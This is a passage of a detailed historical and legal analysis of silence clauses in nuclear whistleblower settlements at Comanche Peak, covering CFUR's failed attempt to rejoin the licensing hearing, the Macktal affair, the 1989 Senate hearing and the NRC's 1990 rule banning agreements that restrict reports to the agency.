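CFUR first tried to get back into the hearing on 8 July 1988, five days before the dismissal. The board told CFUR its petition did not meet the rules and let it withdraw. CFUR tried again on 11 August, and the Commission took over the matter because nobody was sure which NRC body should hear it.

Taylor recorded that soon after CASE's deal became public, Joseph Macktal told newspaper reporters that he had been coerced into his own settlement, that it barred him from testifying, and that he had safety concerns he had never raised with regulators. CFUR included his affidavit and the settlement agreement in a supplement to its petition dated 12 September. Stories about him ran in the Fort Worth and Dallas papers on 13 and 14 September, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In re Joseph J. Macktal* (1989). CFUR argued that it had a good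 reason for filing late because the companies and CASE's lawyers had kept his evidence from the board.

TU Electric replied that CFUR had misread the agreement and that Macktal could tell the NRC or the public about any of his concerns. His allegations had been in the newspapers since January 1986, and by October 1987 NRC staff had closed all but one, which concerned the covers on some electrical enclosures. The utility was right that CFUR could have followed up on Macktal two years earlier, but CFUR could not have known about the clause because Macktal had promised to keep the terms secret. TU Electric also told the Commission that nothing limited the NRC's ability to get information from him. In summarizing the agreement, it mentioned his promise not to appear voluntarily but left out his promise to resist a subpoena.

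### The Commission's order of December 1988

The Commission rejected CFUR's petition on 21 December 1988 in an order known by its number, CLI-88-12. It applied the NRC's test for late petitions, as Judge Johnson (1990), in *Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, later explained. The test had five factors:

- whether the petitioner had good cause for filing late;
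- whether it had other means of protecting its interest;
- how far it could help to develop a sound record;
- how far existing parties would represent its interest;
- how far it would broaden the issues or delay the proceeding.

A petitioner without good cause had to make a compelling case on the other four factors. CFUR said it had left in 1982 because it was short of money and expected CASE, which found it easier to raise funds, to carry on. The Commission answered that a group that relies on another intervenor takes the risk of a settlement. It accepted that CFUR now had no other way to protect its interest and nobody to represent it, but NRC precedent gave those two factors less weight. CFUR did badly on the remaining factors because it had been away for six years, it named no witnesses, and letting it in would restart a closed hearing.

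This part of the order is hard to fault under the NRC's own precedents, and Macktal's agreement doesn't help CFUR's case. The group had left almost three years before Macktal started work at the plant, so his silence cannot explain its absence. The precedents are easier to criticise, because a utility can close the hearing by settling with one group if the other opponents have dropped out to save money and are relying on that group. As The Texas Observer pointed out, CFUR would have come back sooner had it known that CASE was thinking of settling.

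The Commission went on to discuss Macktal's settlement, although it did not have to. It called him only "the specific individual" because he still had a confidentiality agreement with the NRC. It found that the settlement did not stop him from taking his concerns to NRC staff, and wrote that it did "not see a violation of federal law or NRC regulation".

The finding about NRC staff fits the wording of paragraph 3, but the wider statement does not follow from it. Section 210 also protected testimony, so a clause could allow private reports and still restrict testimony that Congress had protected. Macktal wanted to testify partly because he was unhappy with the staff's work, so permission to go back to the staff did little to address his concern.

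In 1988, Section 210 and the NRC's own rule forbade retaliation, and neither expressly forbade a company to buy a promise not to testify. The Commission could have argued that, read literally, they did not treat paying Macktal $35,000 to settle as retaliation. But a contract term can be void as against public policy even if agreeing to it broke no statute. The Commission later said it had examined the agreement solely to see whether Macktal could go to the NRC staff. That inquiry was too narrow to support a general statement about federal law.

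Paragraph 3 also might not have applied to a hearing run by CFUR. If Macktal's former lawyers and their organisations had taken no part in it, he could have argued that he was free to testify.

### The withdrawn comments and the appeal

Five days before the order, Macktal had asked to join the case solely to argue about his settlement. The Commission ruled on CFUR's petition without deciding his request, because the staff and the utility had not yet responded to it. He then asked the Commission to reconsider, fearing that its comments would count against him at the Labor Department, where he was trying to overturn the settlement.

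On 20 April 1989, in CLI-89-06, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down both requests because Macktal had not addressed the five factors and only a party could ask for reconsideration. But the Commission withdrew all its earlier statements about whether the agreement was acceptable or legal, and denied that it had meant to give a "stamp of approval". It conceded that the decision on CFUR "should not have depended on anything in the agreement at all", and now held that the agreement's validity was a matter for the Labor Department. A week later the agency warned plant operators against such clauses, and in early May an NRC spokesman told Peterson that the Commission had "backed off a little".

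The Commission kept its finding that Macktal could speak to NRC staff, and invited him to do so. It also said it was regrettable that he had withheld information from them in 1986. The staff had interviewed him that March, months before the lawyers negotiated the settlement, so the clause cannot have been his reason for withholding the information.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officials asked Macktal for an interview more than ten times between March and June 1989. He insisted on meeting in Washington, where his lawyers were, with thirty days' notice and a promise to conceal which concerns came from him. The NRC refused these conditions, partly because he had already described his concerns to reporters and a Senate subcommittee. He gave the interview in September, after a federal court ordered him to. His conduct weakens his claim that the agreement kept him from talking to NRC staff,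 but it has no bearing on whether the clause had kept him out of the hearing.

CFUR challenged its exclusion in the Fifth Circuit, which in February 1990 refused to hold up the plant's licence while it considered the case. The first reactor started up on 3 April. According to Texas Monthly's *Power Switch*, a TU Electric official telephoned Ellis minutes later, and she offered her congratulations.

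The court ruled for the NRC on 12 April. It would overturn the decision only if the Commission had acted arbitrarily or against the law, and Johnson found that it had not. He accepted that CASE's settlement had surprised CFUR but held that surprise was not good cause. He treated the dispute over Macktal's agreement as moot because the Commission had withdrawn its comments and the Secretary of Labor had since struck out the clause. The ruling did not allow Macktal to testify before the licensing board, which had closed its case in July 1988. The Supreme Court declined to hear CFUR's appeal on 9 October 1990, so TU Electric kept its licence.

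## The 1989 Senate hearing and the search for other silence clauses

On 27 April 1989, a week after the Commission withdrew its remarks about Joseph Macktal's settlement, the NRC's most senior staff official wrote to nuclear companies about agreements like his. Victor Stello, the executive director for operations, told them such agreements were "not acceptable", Peterson reported. Stello warned that a company that prevented employees from raising safety issues broke NRC rules and could face "significant enforcement action".

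The NRC (1992) told Senator Phil Gramm of Texas that Stello had written to all the nuclear utilities, the main engineering firms and reactor suppliers, the fuel plants and the larger users of nuclear materials. His mailing list included more than fifty utilities. He directed the recipients to review their current and past agreements for restrictive clauses. A company that found one had to send the agreement to the NRC. It also had to tell the worker that the company would not enforce the restriction, and that he or she could come to the NRC at any time without fear of retribution.

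The next day Stello wrote to Louis Austin, the president of Brown & Root, a contractor that held no licence for Comanche Peak. This letter was a little milder than the one to licensees, which Stello enclosed because he thought it "may also be pertinent" to the company's dealings with its employees. But he asked Brown & Root to make the same search, release any workers it had restricted, and report by 31 July. The NRC told Gramm that the deadline had been 1 July. That is probably a mistake, because the Associated Press also reported 31 July and several utilities replied in the last days of that month.

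On 3 May the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, raised the matter in a letter to the Secretary of Labor, Elizabeth Dole. Her department had to approve Section 210 settlements, so it was well placed to spot silence clauses.

Pressure from the Senate probably made the NRC act faster. John Breaux of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on nuclear regulation, had criticised Zech and the other commissioners for not condemning the deals and had scheduled a hearing for 4 May with Zech as a witness. Until then the Commission had made no public comment, and the Associated Press described Stello's letters as "private notices".

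### The hearing on 4 May

Breaux's staff had found a second agreement at Comanche Peak. The engineering firm Gibbs & Hill had paid a worker named Lorenzo Polizzi $30,000, and sources on the subcommittee told the Associated Press that the deal prohibited him from testifying before the NRC about safety issues. *Workers paid not to testify* (Burns, 1989) reported that the staff were also looking into a deal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Peterson more accurately called it an offer, since the worker, John Delcore, had never accepted it.

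The day before the hearing, Senate investigators told Korosec that they were examining workers' settlements at other plants as well. Comanche Peak was the only plant they had found where a utility had also paid a public-interest group to settle, and they wanted to know how CASE had come to leave the licensing hearing.

Breaux thought that paying witnesses to withhold testimony "turns the licensing process into a sham". That describes the danger fairly, but the press phrase "silence-for-money" was too broad for the two Texas agreements, which, as written, restricted testimony at hearings but not reports to inspectors.

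According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Macktal told the senators about his safety concerns at the plant and about offers he regarded as bribes. He alleged that Brown & Root had wanted him to drop his labour complaint and not testify to the licensing board or to CASE. Austin also testified to the subcommittee, and an NRC investigator who interviewed him later that year mentioned having read the transcript. The senators also discussed the economics of Rancho Seco, a nuclear plant in California, and the published record is titled *Comanche Peak and Rancho Seco nuclear powerplants* (U.S. Senate, 1989).

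TU Electric defended the clause in the press. Its spokesman, Dave Fiorelli, told Korosec that the clause was meant to keep Macktal from volunteering as a hostile witness in other workers' lawsuits and "was not aimed at safety". He also questioned Macktal's motives, saying Macktal had not raised the issue until more than a year after he stopped working at the plant. If Fiorelli meant the safety concerns, he was wrong, because Macktal had taken them to a newspaper and to NRC staff by March 1986. Macktal's motives also had little bearing on whether a licensing board should have been able to hear him.

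The hearing came too late to help the board at Comanche Peak. Breaux pointed out that Macktal's agreement had come to light only after the board closed its case in July 1988. By May 1989 the first reactor was 99 per cent complete.

### What the companies found

Stello left the search to the companies, which went through their own files, decided which clauses might count as restrictive, and had to report only if they found one. A company that did not answer might have found nothing or hardly looked. One licensee wrote anyway to say it had no such settlements.

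NRC staff therefore telephoned some of the companies that had sent no formal reply or an unclear one. Hannon (1989), in *Responses to Mr. Stello's Letter of April 27, 1987 on Restrictive Language* (the title gets the year wrong), recorded the answers for four plants. The owners of Perry in Ohio and Callaway in Missouri said they had reviewed all their agreements, including those with contractors. The written reply for Davis-Besse, also in Ohio, had seemed to cover only settlements, but the company said its labour contracts and other employment agreements contained no such clauses either. Wisconsin Electric, which ran Point Beach, had read Stello's letter as applying only to Section 210 and had not looked at contractors or subcontractors.

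A search like the one at Point Beach would have missed both Comanche Peak clauses, because contractors had written them. The NRC staff also relied heavily on what companies told them. Quay (1989), in *Settlement Agreements*, closed the question about Nebraska Public Power District after one conversation, in which a man there said the utility's review had covered everything.

The wording of Stello's letter may have led some companies to overlook restrictive clauses. One of his examples, which The Washington Post printed, was a term that limited the freedom of a worker or the worker's lawyer to give safety information to "an NRC staff member". He made clear that there were other kinds, but a company lawyer who relied on that example could have missed an agreement like Polizzi's, which allowed any report to the staff and restricted only testimony.

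Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said the companies had found more than a dozen agreements with restrictive or at least questionable wording. Several companies were still searching at the time. By 29 August the number had reached 18, according to a letter from the NRC to Breaux that the industry later found in the agency's public files.

The true number of restrictive agreements could be higher than 18 because some companies searched narrowly. It could also be lower, since the 18 agreements had clauses that "could be construed to be restrictive", and some may have been harmless on a fair reading. Outsiders could not check because the agreements' confidentiality terms kept the details from the public.

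The search's most useful finding was that some of the agreements had nothing to do with Section 210. They settled ordinary lawsuits, brought on various grounds in state and federal courts. The Labor Department could demand to see a settlement of a complaint made to it, as it had in Macktal's case, but it had no part in an ordinary lawsuit over a dismissal. Even a thorough review by the department would therefore have missed these agreements.

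Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers who had taken over Macktal's case, tried to get the documents from the NRC in October 1989. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (Kohn, 1989) covered settlements from ten companies besides those at Comanche Peak, among them Georgia Power, Pacific Gas & Electric, Bechtel and the company that ran Three Mile Island. It also covered any other settlement in which Billie Garde, Macktal's former lawyer, had acted. The list suggests how widely Kohn thought the practice had spread, though for some companies he was asking for whatever the NRC might have, without knowing of a restrictive clause.

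The count changed the industry's public position. In September, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), which spoke for the nuclear companies, had complained that the NRC was proposing a new rule on the evidence of a single case. In November, Breaux wrote to the council about its comments, and its officials met his staff on 4 December. On 15 December, in NUMARC's *Proposed Rule Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), vice-president Joe Colvin cited the 18 agreements and withdrew the objection. He also endorsed a form of settlement that Breaux had praised on the Senate floor. It came from Northeast Utilities, the owner of Millstone, where Delcore had been offered the terms that Breaux's staff investigated that spring.

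### The letters to workers

When the NRC's own review found that an agreement might restrict a worker, the agency sent a certified letter telling the worker to disregard any limit on communicating with the NRC. It also asked about any safety issue the worker had withheld because of the agreement. The NRC did not write to Macktal and two others, because it had already been in touch with them about their settlements.

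The letters were a sensible remedy because a worker might not believe a former employer who offered to release him. But they arrived months or years after the worker had signed, and they could not reopen a licensing hearing that had closed in the meantime.

There is no sign that the letters uncovered a hidden defect. When the NRC described them to Gramm three years later, it did not report how many workers had answered or what they said. A serious new problem would have been worth mentioning, so there probably was none, but this is weak evidence. Some workers may have had nothing to add, while others may still have been afraid for their jobs or their settlement money. In a 1989 reply to Senator Lloyd Bentsen, the agency went further and claimed to have acted to ensure that restrictive language "has not prevented disclosure of safety issues", but the letters could only free people to speak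 from then on, not establish what they would have said earlier.

The NRC did not punish the companies for the clauses it found. In October 1989, Delcore asked it to act on the settlement that Connecticut Light & Power and a contractor, W. J. Barney, had offered him. According to Heaney, Delcore said the companies' illegal conduct had continued until 25 April 1989, two days before Stello's letter. Edward Wenzinger, a branch chief in an NRC regional office, replied after the agency had adopted its 1990 rule. He wrote that the NRC had found restrictive provisions in a number of signed agreements and considered them void. He saw no need for further action on past agreements, or on one that a company had only proposed, because the industry had received a clear message and the rules were now explicit.

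This was lenient, given that Stello had threatened enforcement. It may have been a reasonable way to get companies to search their files honestly, since a company that expected a fine would have had a reason to report no clauses. It also meant that companies lost little by having used silence clauses before 1990. The worker had stayed out of the hearing for as long as it mattered, and the company had to give up only a restriction it no longer needed. Brown & Root later argued in *Macktal v. Brown & Root* that the NRC's instructions had made Macktal's clause moot.

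### The investigation of Macktal's allegations

In April 1989 Stello also asked the NRC's Office of Investigations to investigate Macktal's allegations about his own settlement. He wrote in *Request for Investigation* (Stello, 1989) that the settlement's limits on Macktal's participation in NRC proceedings might violate 10 CFR 50.7, the agency's rule against retaliation, depending on what the parties had intended. He was more doubtful about Macktal's broader claim that the settlement stopped him from telling the NRC anything, which the written terms did not clearly support.

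In his second affidavit, Macktal swore that the settlement forbade him to raise "the very safety concerns" that Garde, his lawyer, had instructed him to keep from the staff in his confidential interview in March 1986. Garde said she knew of nothing he had left out. Stello noticed the passage and asked investigators to find out what Macktal had withheld and how important it was. He gave the request high priority and wanted results by June, because TU Electric planned to load fuel into the first reactor in early October.

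On 1 May the Commission told the investigators to start as soon as possible, but it directed them to two events: a meeting of several hours between Macktal and Austin at a motel in Stephenville, Texas, and Austin's alleged telephone call about moving to Arizona.

The investigators could not get Macktal to talk to them. He had declined to meet NRC staff while he was in Washington for the Senate hearing, although his lawyers were there too. According to *Joseph J. Macktal, OI Case No. 4-89-008* (Hayes 1989), Hayes's office began trying to arrange an interview on 10 May and served a subpoena on 5 June, ordering Macktal to appear ten days later with his documents. On 12 June the investigators offered to postpone for up to five days. The next day Kohn set out Macktal's conditions for an interview, and the investigators rejected them at once.

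On 22 June the Commission refused to cancel the subpoena but moved the date to 6 July. It said the NRC's Texas office was less than two hours' drive from Macktal's home and close to the plant, so he could point out his concerns on a tour if necessary. It would reconsider confidentiality after the interview, but said he had not explained how he would be harmed if the utility could tell which allegations were his. Macktal still did not appear. The government went to a federal court, where he appeared without a lawyer on 18 August and 11 September. The judge then ordered him to testify, and the NRC interviewed him on 18 September, accompanied by Michael Kohn, another of his lawyers.

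Taylor, who had succeeded Stello, reported the outcome to the Commission on 23 May 1990 in SECY-90-188. By then the first reactor had been running for seven weeks. The investigators had also interviewed Austin, Garde, a former Brown & Root lawyer and a lawyer for the Senate committee. They found that Macktal had approached Austin first, and that Austin had made a simple offer to settle the labour case. They found no evidence of illegal activity by Austin or Brown & Root regarding the meetings.

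That finding cleared Austin of bribing a witness, as far as the investigators could tell, but it did not settle whether paragraph 3 broke the NRC's rule. Stello had asked that question, and Taylor's paper does not answer it, although Taylor recommended no further action. Even if Brown & Root behaved properly at the motel, it could still have paid for a promise that the NRC should not have tolerated.

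NRC engineers questioned Macktal on the same day in September. According to Taylor, everything Macktal raised either added detail to his old allegations or repeated what others had already reported, and the staff knew about all of it. This is good evidence that his clause had not hidden a serious defect. Macktal had spent a year telling newspapers and senators that he had undisclosed concerns, so he had a strong reason to produce one if he could.

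It is much weaker evidence that silence clauses in general were harmless. Macktal had talked to the press and the NRC months before he settled. A clause is likely to do more damage when a worker signs before telling anyone, and investigators are also least likely to find such a worker. The engineers also compared Macktal's concerns with what they knew in September 1989, after TU Electric had spent years reinspecting the plant. If the clause had kept Macktal from telling the licensing board in 1987 about a fault that another worker reported in 1988, it would have delayed the discovery by a year, but the engineers would already have known about the fault by 1989.

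Macktal could also have told the licensing board how the staff handled his allegations and how managers treated workers who reported faults, which a technical interview could not test.

In April 1992 Macktal took his case to Gramm, enclosing a list of safety concerns that he had sworn to nine days before the 1989 interview. Gramm passed the case to the NRC. Taylor replied that the agency had dealt with the concerns when Macktal first raised them. Macktal had also complained about the in-house programme SAFETEAM. Taylor wrote that, before the first reactor was licensed, inspectors had found that the programme protected employees' confidentiality and investigated their concerns thoroughly. The NRC planned to inspect SAFETEAM again before licensing the second reactor, but planned no further action on Macktal's allegations.

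## The 1990 rule banning agreements that restrict reports to the NRC

On 18 July 1989 the Secretary of Labor, Elizabeth Dole, refused to enforce a clause in Lorenzo Polizzi's settlement with the engineering firm Gibbs & Hill. The clause barred him from testifying voluntarily in NRC proceedings about Comanche Peak, though he could otherwise take all his safety concerns to the agency. Dole approved the rest of the agreement and dismissed his complaint.

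According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dole found that the clause cut off communication that government agencies needed to do their work. Polizzi's freedom to talk to the NRC did not make the clause acceptable, because a private conversation with an inspector could not replace sworn testimony that the parties could test at a hearing.

The Labor Department might also need a worker's evidence. In December 1989 Dole relied on *Polizzi* in *Bittner v. Fuel Economy Contracting*, a case summarised in the department's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. The contractor argued that the public had no remaining interest in the department's review of private settlements because the NRC had already forbidden clauses restricting safety reports. Dole disagreed, because her department needed information for its own retaliation investigations and hearings, and a worker's freedom to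 talk to the NRC did not guarantee that the department would get it. She added that unfair terms, such as too little money or a ban on reapplying for a job, could discourage other workers from reporting safety violations.

Dole held Polizzi's clause void as against public policy without finding that it violated Section 210. Gibbs & Hill therefore could not enforce the clause but faced no penalty for writing it, and another company could write a similar one at little risk. The NRC, by contrast, could fine licensees, and its rule could cover agreements that never reached the Labor Department.

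### From supervising contractors to a direct ban

The NRC published its proposed rule on the same day as the Labor Department's decision in *Polizzi*. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the NRC had signed the text on 12 July. But the two agencies had corresponded, and Commissioner James Curtiss later wrote that the Labor Department had adopted the argument in the NRC's letter of 3 May.

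The proposal would have made every licensee and applicant "assure" that neither it nor its contractors and subcontractors imposed restrictive terms on employees. Each would have had sixty days to adopt procedures for three tasks:

- telling its contractors and subcontractors about the ban;
- finding out about every Section 210 complaint against them that arose from its work;
- reviewing their Section 210 settlements in advance.

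The final rule, published on 21 March 1990, simply banned the agreements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave *Polizzi* as its main reason for dropping the procedures. There, Dole had confirmed that Labor Department judges must review a settlement before dismissing a case, so the NRC saw less need for licensees to review it too. This was reasonable for Section 210 settlements, but the ban also covered settlements of ordinary lawsuits, which neither version of the rule required anyone to review.

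The NRC warned licensees that it would hold them responsible for contractors' violations connected with their licensed work "whether or not they are specifically aware" of them. Licensees could choose how to prevent violations, for example by writing a ban into their contracts or asking to see settlements. The NRC also wrote in its explanation that the final rule required licensees to notify contractors of the ban, but the amendments contain no such requirement.

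The rule took effect on 20 April 1990, seventeen days after the first reactor at Comanche Peak started up. It covered power reactors as well as licensees that handled radioactive materials, nuclear fuel or waste. Parallel paragraphs in other parts of the NRC's regulations extended it to those licensees.

### The wording of the final rule

The power reactor version, 10 CFR 50.7(f), is a single sentence that begins "No agreement", so it applies to a forbidden contract no matter who wrote it. The NRC also amended paragraph (c) of the same section so that the agency could act when a licensee, an applicant, or one of their contractors or subcontractors broke the ban.

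The rule applies only to agreements that affect the "compensation, terms, conditions and privileges of employment". Section 210 uses almost the same words to describe the retaliation it forbids. Such agreements include hiring contracts, union contracts and settlements of lawsuits over a dismissal, as well as settlements of Section 210 complaints, which the rule gives as an example. The rule does not cover an ordinary purchase order.

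Such an agreement may not "contain" a forbidden provision, so a company breaks the rule by putting the term in the contract, even if it never tries to enforce it. This improves on the public policy doctrine, which helps only when somebody challenges the clause.

The rule protects "an employee", and the NRC makes clear in its summary that this includes former employees. The rule would be of little use otherwise, because many workers who settle have already lost their jobs.

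The NRC also changed the conduct that agreements could not restrict, from "voluntarily providing" information about possible violations to anyone within the Commission to "participating in protected activity", which includes reporting to the NRC. The agency's existing list of protected activities already included testifying in its proceedings and asking it to act against an employer, so the ban now clearly covered both. The change also removed the word "voluntarily", which a company might have used to argue that it could still make a worker resist a subpoena, since testimony under subpoena is not voluntary. The only reason the NRC gave was that it wanted its employee protection rules to cover the same conduct throughout.

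The sentence also extends the ban to "other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities", so a worker can report a weakness in a plant's security, for example, without first deciding whether it violates anything.

The rule forbids terms that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. The first two verbs are fairly easy to apply. A promise never to contact the NRC prohibits reports, and Polizzi's clause restricted testimony. "Otherwise discourage" covers terms that leave a worker free to report but make it risky or awkward. One likely example is Joseph Macktal's promise to repay his settlement if he disclosed its terms. The agency did not define the phrase, but its discussion of trade secrets suggests what it had in mind, since it thought that making employees follow set procedures before reporting would probably inhibit them.

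Several companies pointed out that the phrase, read literally, could forbid almost any settlement. Cleveland Electric and Wisconsin Electric argued that a worker who has taken money to drop a claim has less reason to complain to the NRC. But the rule bans a "provision" that discourages protected activity, and this worker loses interest because the dispute is over. The law firm Conner & Wetterhahn gave a harder example, a worker who accepts a lump sum instead of getting his job back. Giving up the job is a term of the agreement, and he might have found more to report if he had returned to the plant. Even so, the term leaves him free to report what he knows.

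The NRC probably did not intend either result, since it said several times that it supported settlements. But it kept the phrase without explaining which terms it prohibited, so companies had to judge for themselves whether a vague term, such as a non-disparagement clause, violated the rule.

### Who commented

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 43 comments on the proposal. Thirty-six opposed it and seven supported it with changes, but nearly all the commenters endorsed its aim.

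These figures are a poor guide to how many people had thought independently about the rule. Most letters came from utilities and their suppliers, and many endorsed the comments of NUMARC, an industry group whose members included every nuclear utility. Georgia Power and Alabama Power sent the same short letter, signed by the same man. The letters for Cleveland Electric and Wisconsin Electric match almost word for word. The docket lists only 42 comments from before the final rule, two of them from NUMARC. The forty-third came from a Babcock & Wilcox company in December 1990, nine months late, and objected to duties the NRC had already dropped.

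### Contractors and costs

Almost half the commenters thought the proposal was too broad. It would have made a utility responsible for the labour agreements of all its suppliers and their suppliers, even those that did no nuclear work. Cleveland Electric asked whether a utility that bought a light bulb from General Electric would have to check General Electric's employment agreements. The Mayo Clinic, which the rule would also have covered, noted that many of a large organisation's contractors have nothing to do with its NRC licence.

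NUMARC reported that one utility had more than 10,500 open nuclear procurement contracts, not counting subcontracts. Its first letter mistakenly said that the NRC expected the rule to require about 3.7 million hours of paperwork a year from reactor licensees. NUMARC sent a corrected letter the next day, which put the NRC's estimate at eight hours a year for each licensee.

TU Electric had a particular interest in the question because two contractors at its plant had written the clauses that prompted the rulemaking. It wanted the NRC to extend the rule requiring suppliers to report defective components, so that contractors would also have to report their own settlements. Conner & Wetterhahn went further and argued that the NRC had no legal authority to punish a licensee for how a contractor treated its employees. The firm reasoned that a utility cannot inspect a contractor's motives the way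 it can inspect the contractor's welds.

The NRC replied that contractors did so much licensed work that a rule for licensees alone would achieve little. It had long held that a licensee could hire someone else to do the work but remained responsible for following the rules, and it had applied this principle to harassment by contractors in a 1985 decision about Three Mile Island. The distinction between welds and motives also matters less here than in a retaliation case, because a silence clause is a written term that a utility can ask to see.

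The Washington Public Power Supply System, which ran a nuclear plant in Washington State, made a better practical objection. It predicted that a contractor that had bought a worker's silence would not report itself to the utility, especially if the NRC would then punish the utility, which was the contractor's customer. The final rule dropped the duty to report, but a utility could still face a penalty for an agreement that its contractor had good reason to hide.

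The Supply System also asked for a safe harbour. It wanted the NRC to publish standard wording and to treat any utility that used it, and required its contractors to use it, as having complied. The agency did not provide one. Utilities therefore still had a reason to look for hidden clauses, but a careful utility could still be held responsible for a contractor's dishonesty.

NUMARC and several utilities wanted to limit the rule to Section 210 settlements. The NRC refused because its 1989 search had also found restrictive terms in settlements of ordinary lawsuits.

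### Whether the rule was redundant

Many companies thought existing law was enough. Section 210 and the NRC's own rule already forbade retaliation, and a poster known as Form 3 told workers at nuclear sites that they could go to the NRC. By the time the companies commented, *Polizzi* had made restrictive clauses unenforceable, and the NRC had told the industry in an April letter to stop using them. Cleveland Electric added that federal criminal law already covered anyone who corruptly persuaded a witness not to testify.

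Some opponents also quoted the Commission's withdrawn comment that it saw nothing illegal in Macktal's agreement. Conner & Wetterhahn used the comment to argue that the single case behind the proposal had shown no problem. The firm mentioned only in a footnote that the Commission had since said it was not ruling on the agreement's legality.

The NRC answered that no court had decided whether Section 210 forbade restrictive settlements, and that its own regulations did not mention them. *Polizzi* rested on public policy, and relying on that would leave "a variety of individuals" to judge which clauses were acceptable. The existing law had also not stopped lawyers from writing these clauses, since companies had signed more than a dozen questionable agreements while it was in force.

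The agency relied on *Polizzi* for the opposite point when NUMARC asked for a backfit analysis, a study the NRC must make before it imposes certain new requirements on existing plants, to show that the gain in safety justifies the cost. The NRC replied that no analysis was necessary because it had removed the new procedures and, given *Polizzi*, doubted that even the proposal had imposed anything new. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that the rule was not redundant, unless the new part was the penalty. Elsewhere in the same document, the NRC described the rule as letting it take enforcement action over agreements "already declared to be against public policy".

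### Fewer settlements

Companies warned that they would have less reason to settle. Duke Power wrote that an employer wants to know a case is over, and so wants some guarantee that the worker won't raise the same concerns in another forum. Brown & Root had given much the same reason for the clause in Macktal's settlement.

Billie Garde shared part of this fear, although she had spent her career on the other side. She sent her comments in late September, after the deadline but with the NRC's permission, and disclosed that the rule stemmed partly from a settlement in which she had represented the worker. She agreed that no settlement should stop anyone from taking safety concerns to the NRC. But she thought the proposal would also prevent a worker from accepting a resolution and fading "into the background", leaving the company with no incentive to do anything except "litigate the worker to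 exhaustion".

Garde thought the ban would help only if the NRC also did more to protect workers from retaliation. She described the case of Sam Thompson, a security manager at the Fermi plant in Michigan, who filed a Section 210 complaint in 1986 and later settled with Detroit Edison. In February 1989 an NRC regional office wrote that it would consider enforcement once the Secretary of Labor ruled on his case. Garde pointed out that this ruling would never come, because the settlement had ended the only case about how the company treated him. Nobody had looked at whether his treatment had frightened his colleagues.

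The NRC did not think the rule would significantly affect workers' ability to settle. It had removed the advance reviews, which would have caused delay and might have required one contractor to get approval from several utilities. It considered a detailed complaint, evidently Garde's, about its enforcement record to be beyond the scope of the rule and passed it to its enforcement office.

This reply dealt with delay but not with the size of settlements. If companies had been paying partly for silence, they would presumably offer less once they could not buy it, and some might not settle at all. Neither the NRC nor its critics had figures on this. A smaller payment would be a real loss to an unemployed worker, but any part of the money that bought silence was paid to withhold information the public needed.

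### Trade secrets and complaints to management

Westinghouse, which designed reactors, feared that employees would ignore their confidentiality agreements and hand its trade secrets to the NRC. NUMARC wanted the NRC to keep such material confidential until the agency returned it or the owner had a chance to argue for protecting it.

The NRC replied that its regulations already protected proprietary information. An employer could require employees only to tell the agency that material might be proprietary, so that NRC staff could handle it properly. The employer could not make them go through a company procedure first. This seems the right balance, because the company's main risk is publication, which the agency can prevent, whereas an employee who must ask permission has to reveal the report to the employer.

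Bob Leach of Brattleboro, Vermont, thought a licensee should be able to require employees to give managers a chance to fix a problem before going to the NRC. Otherwise, he worried, a resentful employee could let a violation happen to embarrass the company. The NRC agreed that it was better for workers to tell their managers first, because managers could act fastest. But it insisted that workers who did not trust their managers must be free to come to the agency, and that earning that trust was the company's job.

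### Whether one open channel was enough

The NRC had asked for views on the question raised in *Polizzi*, whether a settlement could keep a worker away from a licensing board if the worker could still reach the agency in some other way. In separate views published with the proposal, Commissioner Thomas Roberts said he thought such agreements were legal and saw no safety reason to stop workers from "bargaining away" some ways of reaching the NRC. He also objected to the government interfering in contracts between licensees and contractors.

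TU Electric agreed that limited restrictions should be allowed if other avenues were "available and protected". NUMARC thought some limits on witnesses appearing before a board were appropriate "to maintain a viable adjudicatory process", but did not explain how having fewer witnesses would achieve that. General Electric wanted to be able to settle with a whistleblower who agreed to stop actively pursuing a petition for NRC enforcement.

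Northeast Utilities, the owner of the Millstone plant, offered the most developed alternative. Its letter to the NRC described what it wanted a settlement to be able to do:

- A worker could always bring additional safety concerns to the NRC.
- Once the worker had reported a concern, the settlement could limit "further treatment of the issue in prescribed circumstances".
- The settlement could keep the worker from taking concerns to outside forums such as the media, but not to the government agencies responsible for other kinds of safety.

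Colvin (1989) endorsed the settlement wording that Northeast had sent Senator Breaux, calling it consistent with the principles in NUMARC's September comments. Those comments had defended limits on appearing before licensing boards, so the industry had not clearly given up that position. Colvin also asked the NRC again to consider the earlier recommendations.

Northeast's distinction between new and old concerns would have restricted people such as Macktal, who wanted to testify about concerns he had already reported. The distinction sounds fair to a company that has already answered a complaint, but a worker whose first report brings no action has the most reason to report the problem elsewhere. The two sides might also disagree about whether a new detail counted as a new concern, and the worker would bear the risk of guessing wrong.

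Susan Hiatt, representing the citizens' group Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy (OCRE), argued for protecting testimony. She pointed out that licensing boards must decide on a full record and that the parties have a duty to tell them about relevant developments. If an intervenor raised an issue that only one whistleblower could speak to, and that person did not testify, the board might refuse to admit the issue or dismiss it before a hearing. The intervenor would then lose its right to a hearing because of an agreement it had never signed.

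Hiatt also answered Roberts on freedom of contract, arguing that Congress had already limited it in Section 210 and in the laws against discrimination by race, sex and age, and that a rule against buying a worker's testimony would be a small addition to those limits.

Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The Illinois Department of Nuclear Safety, which prepared the state's emergency plans for reactor accidents, saw no purpose in such agreements except to hide questionable work. The Washington Public Power Supply System opposed the rule, but thought that any rule should be as "black and white as possible", because a partial ban would lead to lawsuits over fine distinctions. Garde, whom Macktal was by then suing over his settlement, thought that a complete ban would also prevent misunderstandings between lawyers and clients about what was negotiable.

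Five commenters on this question favoured allowing some restrictions, and four favoured none. The NRC sided with the four. It cited *Polizzi* and added that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to write guidance distinguishing "good" restrictions from "bad" ones. This is a sensible reason for a simple rule, but it is weaker than Hiatt's, because a skilled drafter could perhaps have written an exception for testimony, while Hiatt explained why the NRC should not want one.

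### What the NRC declined to require

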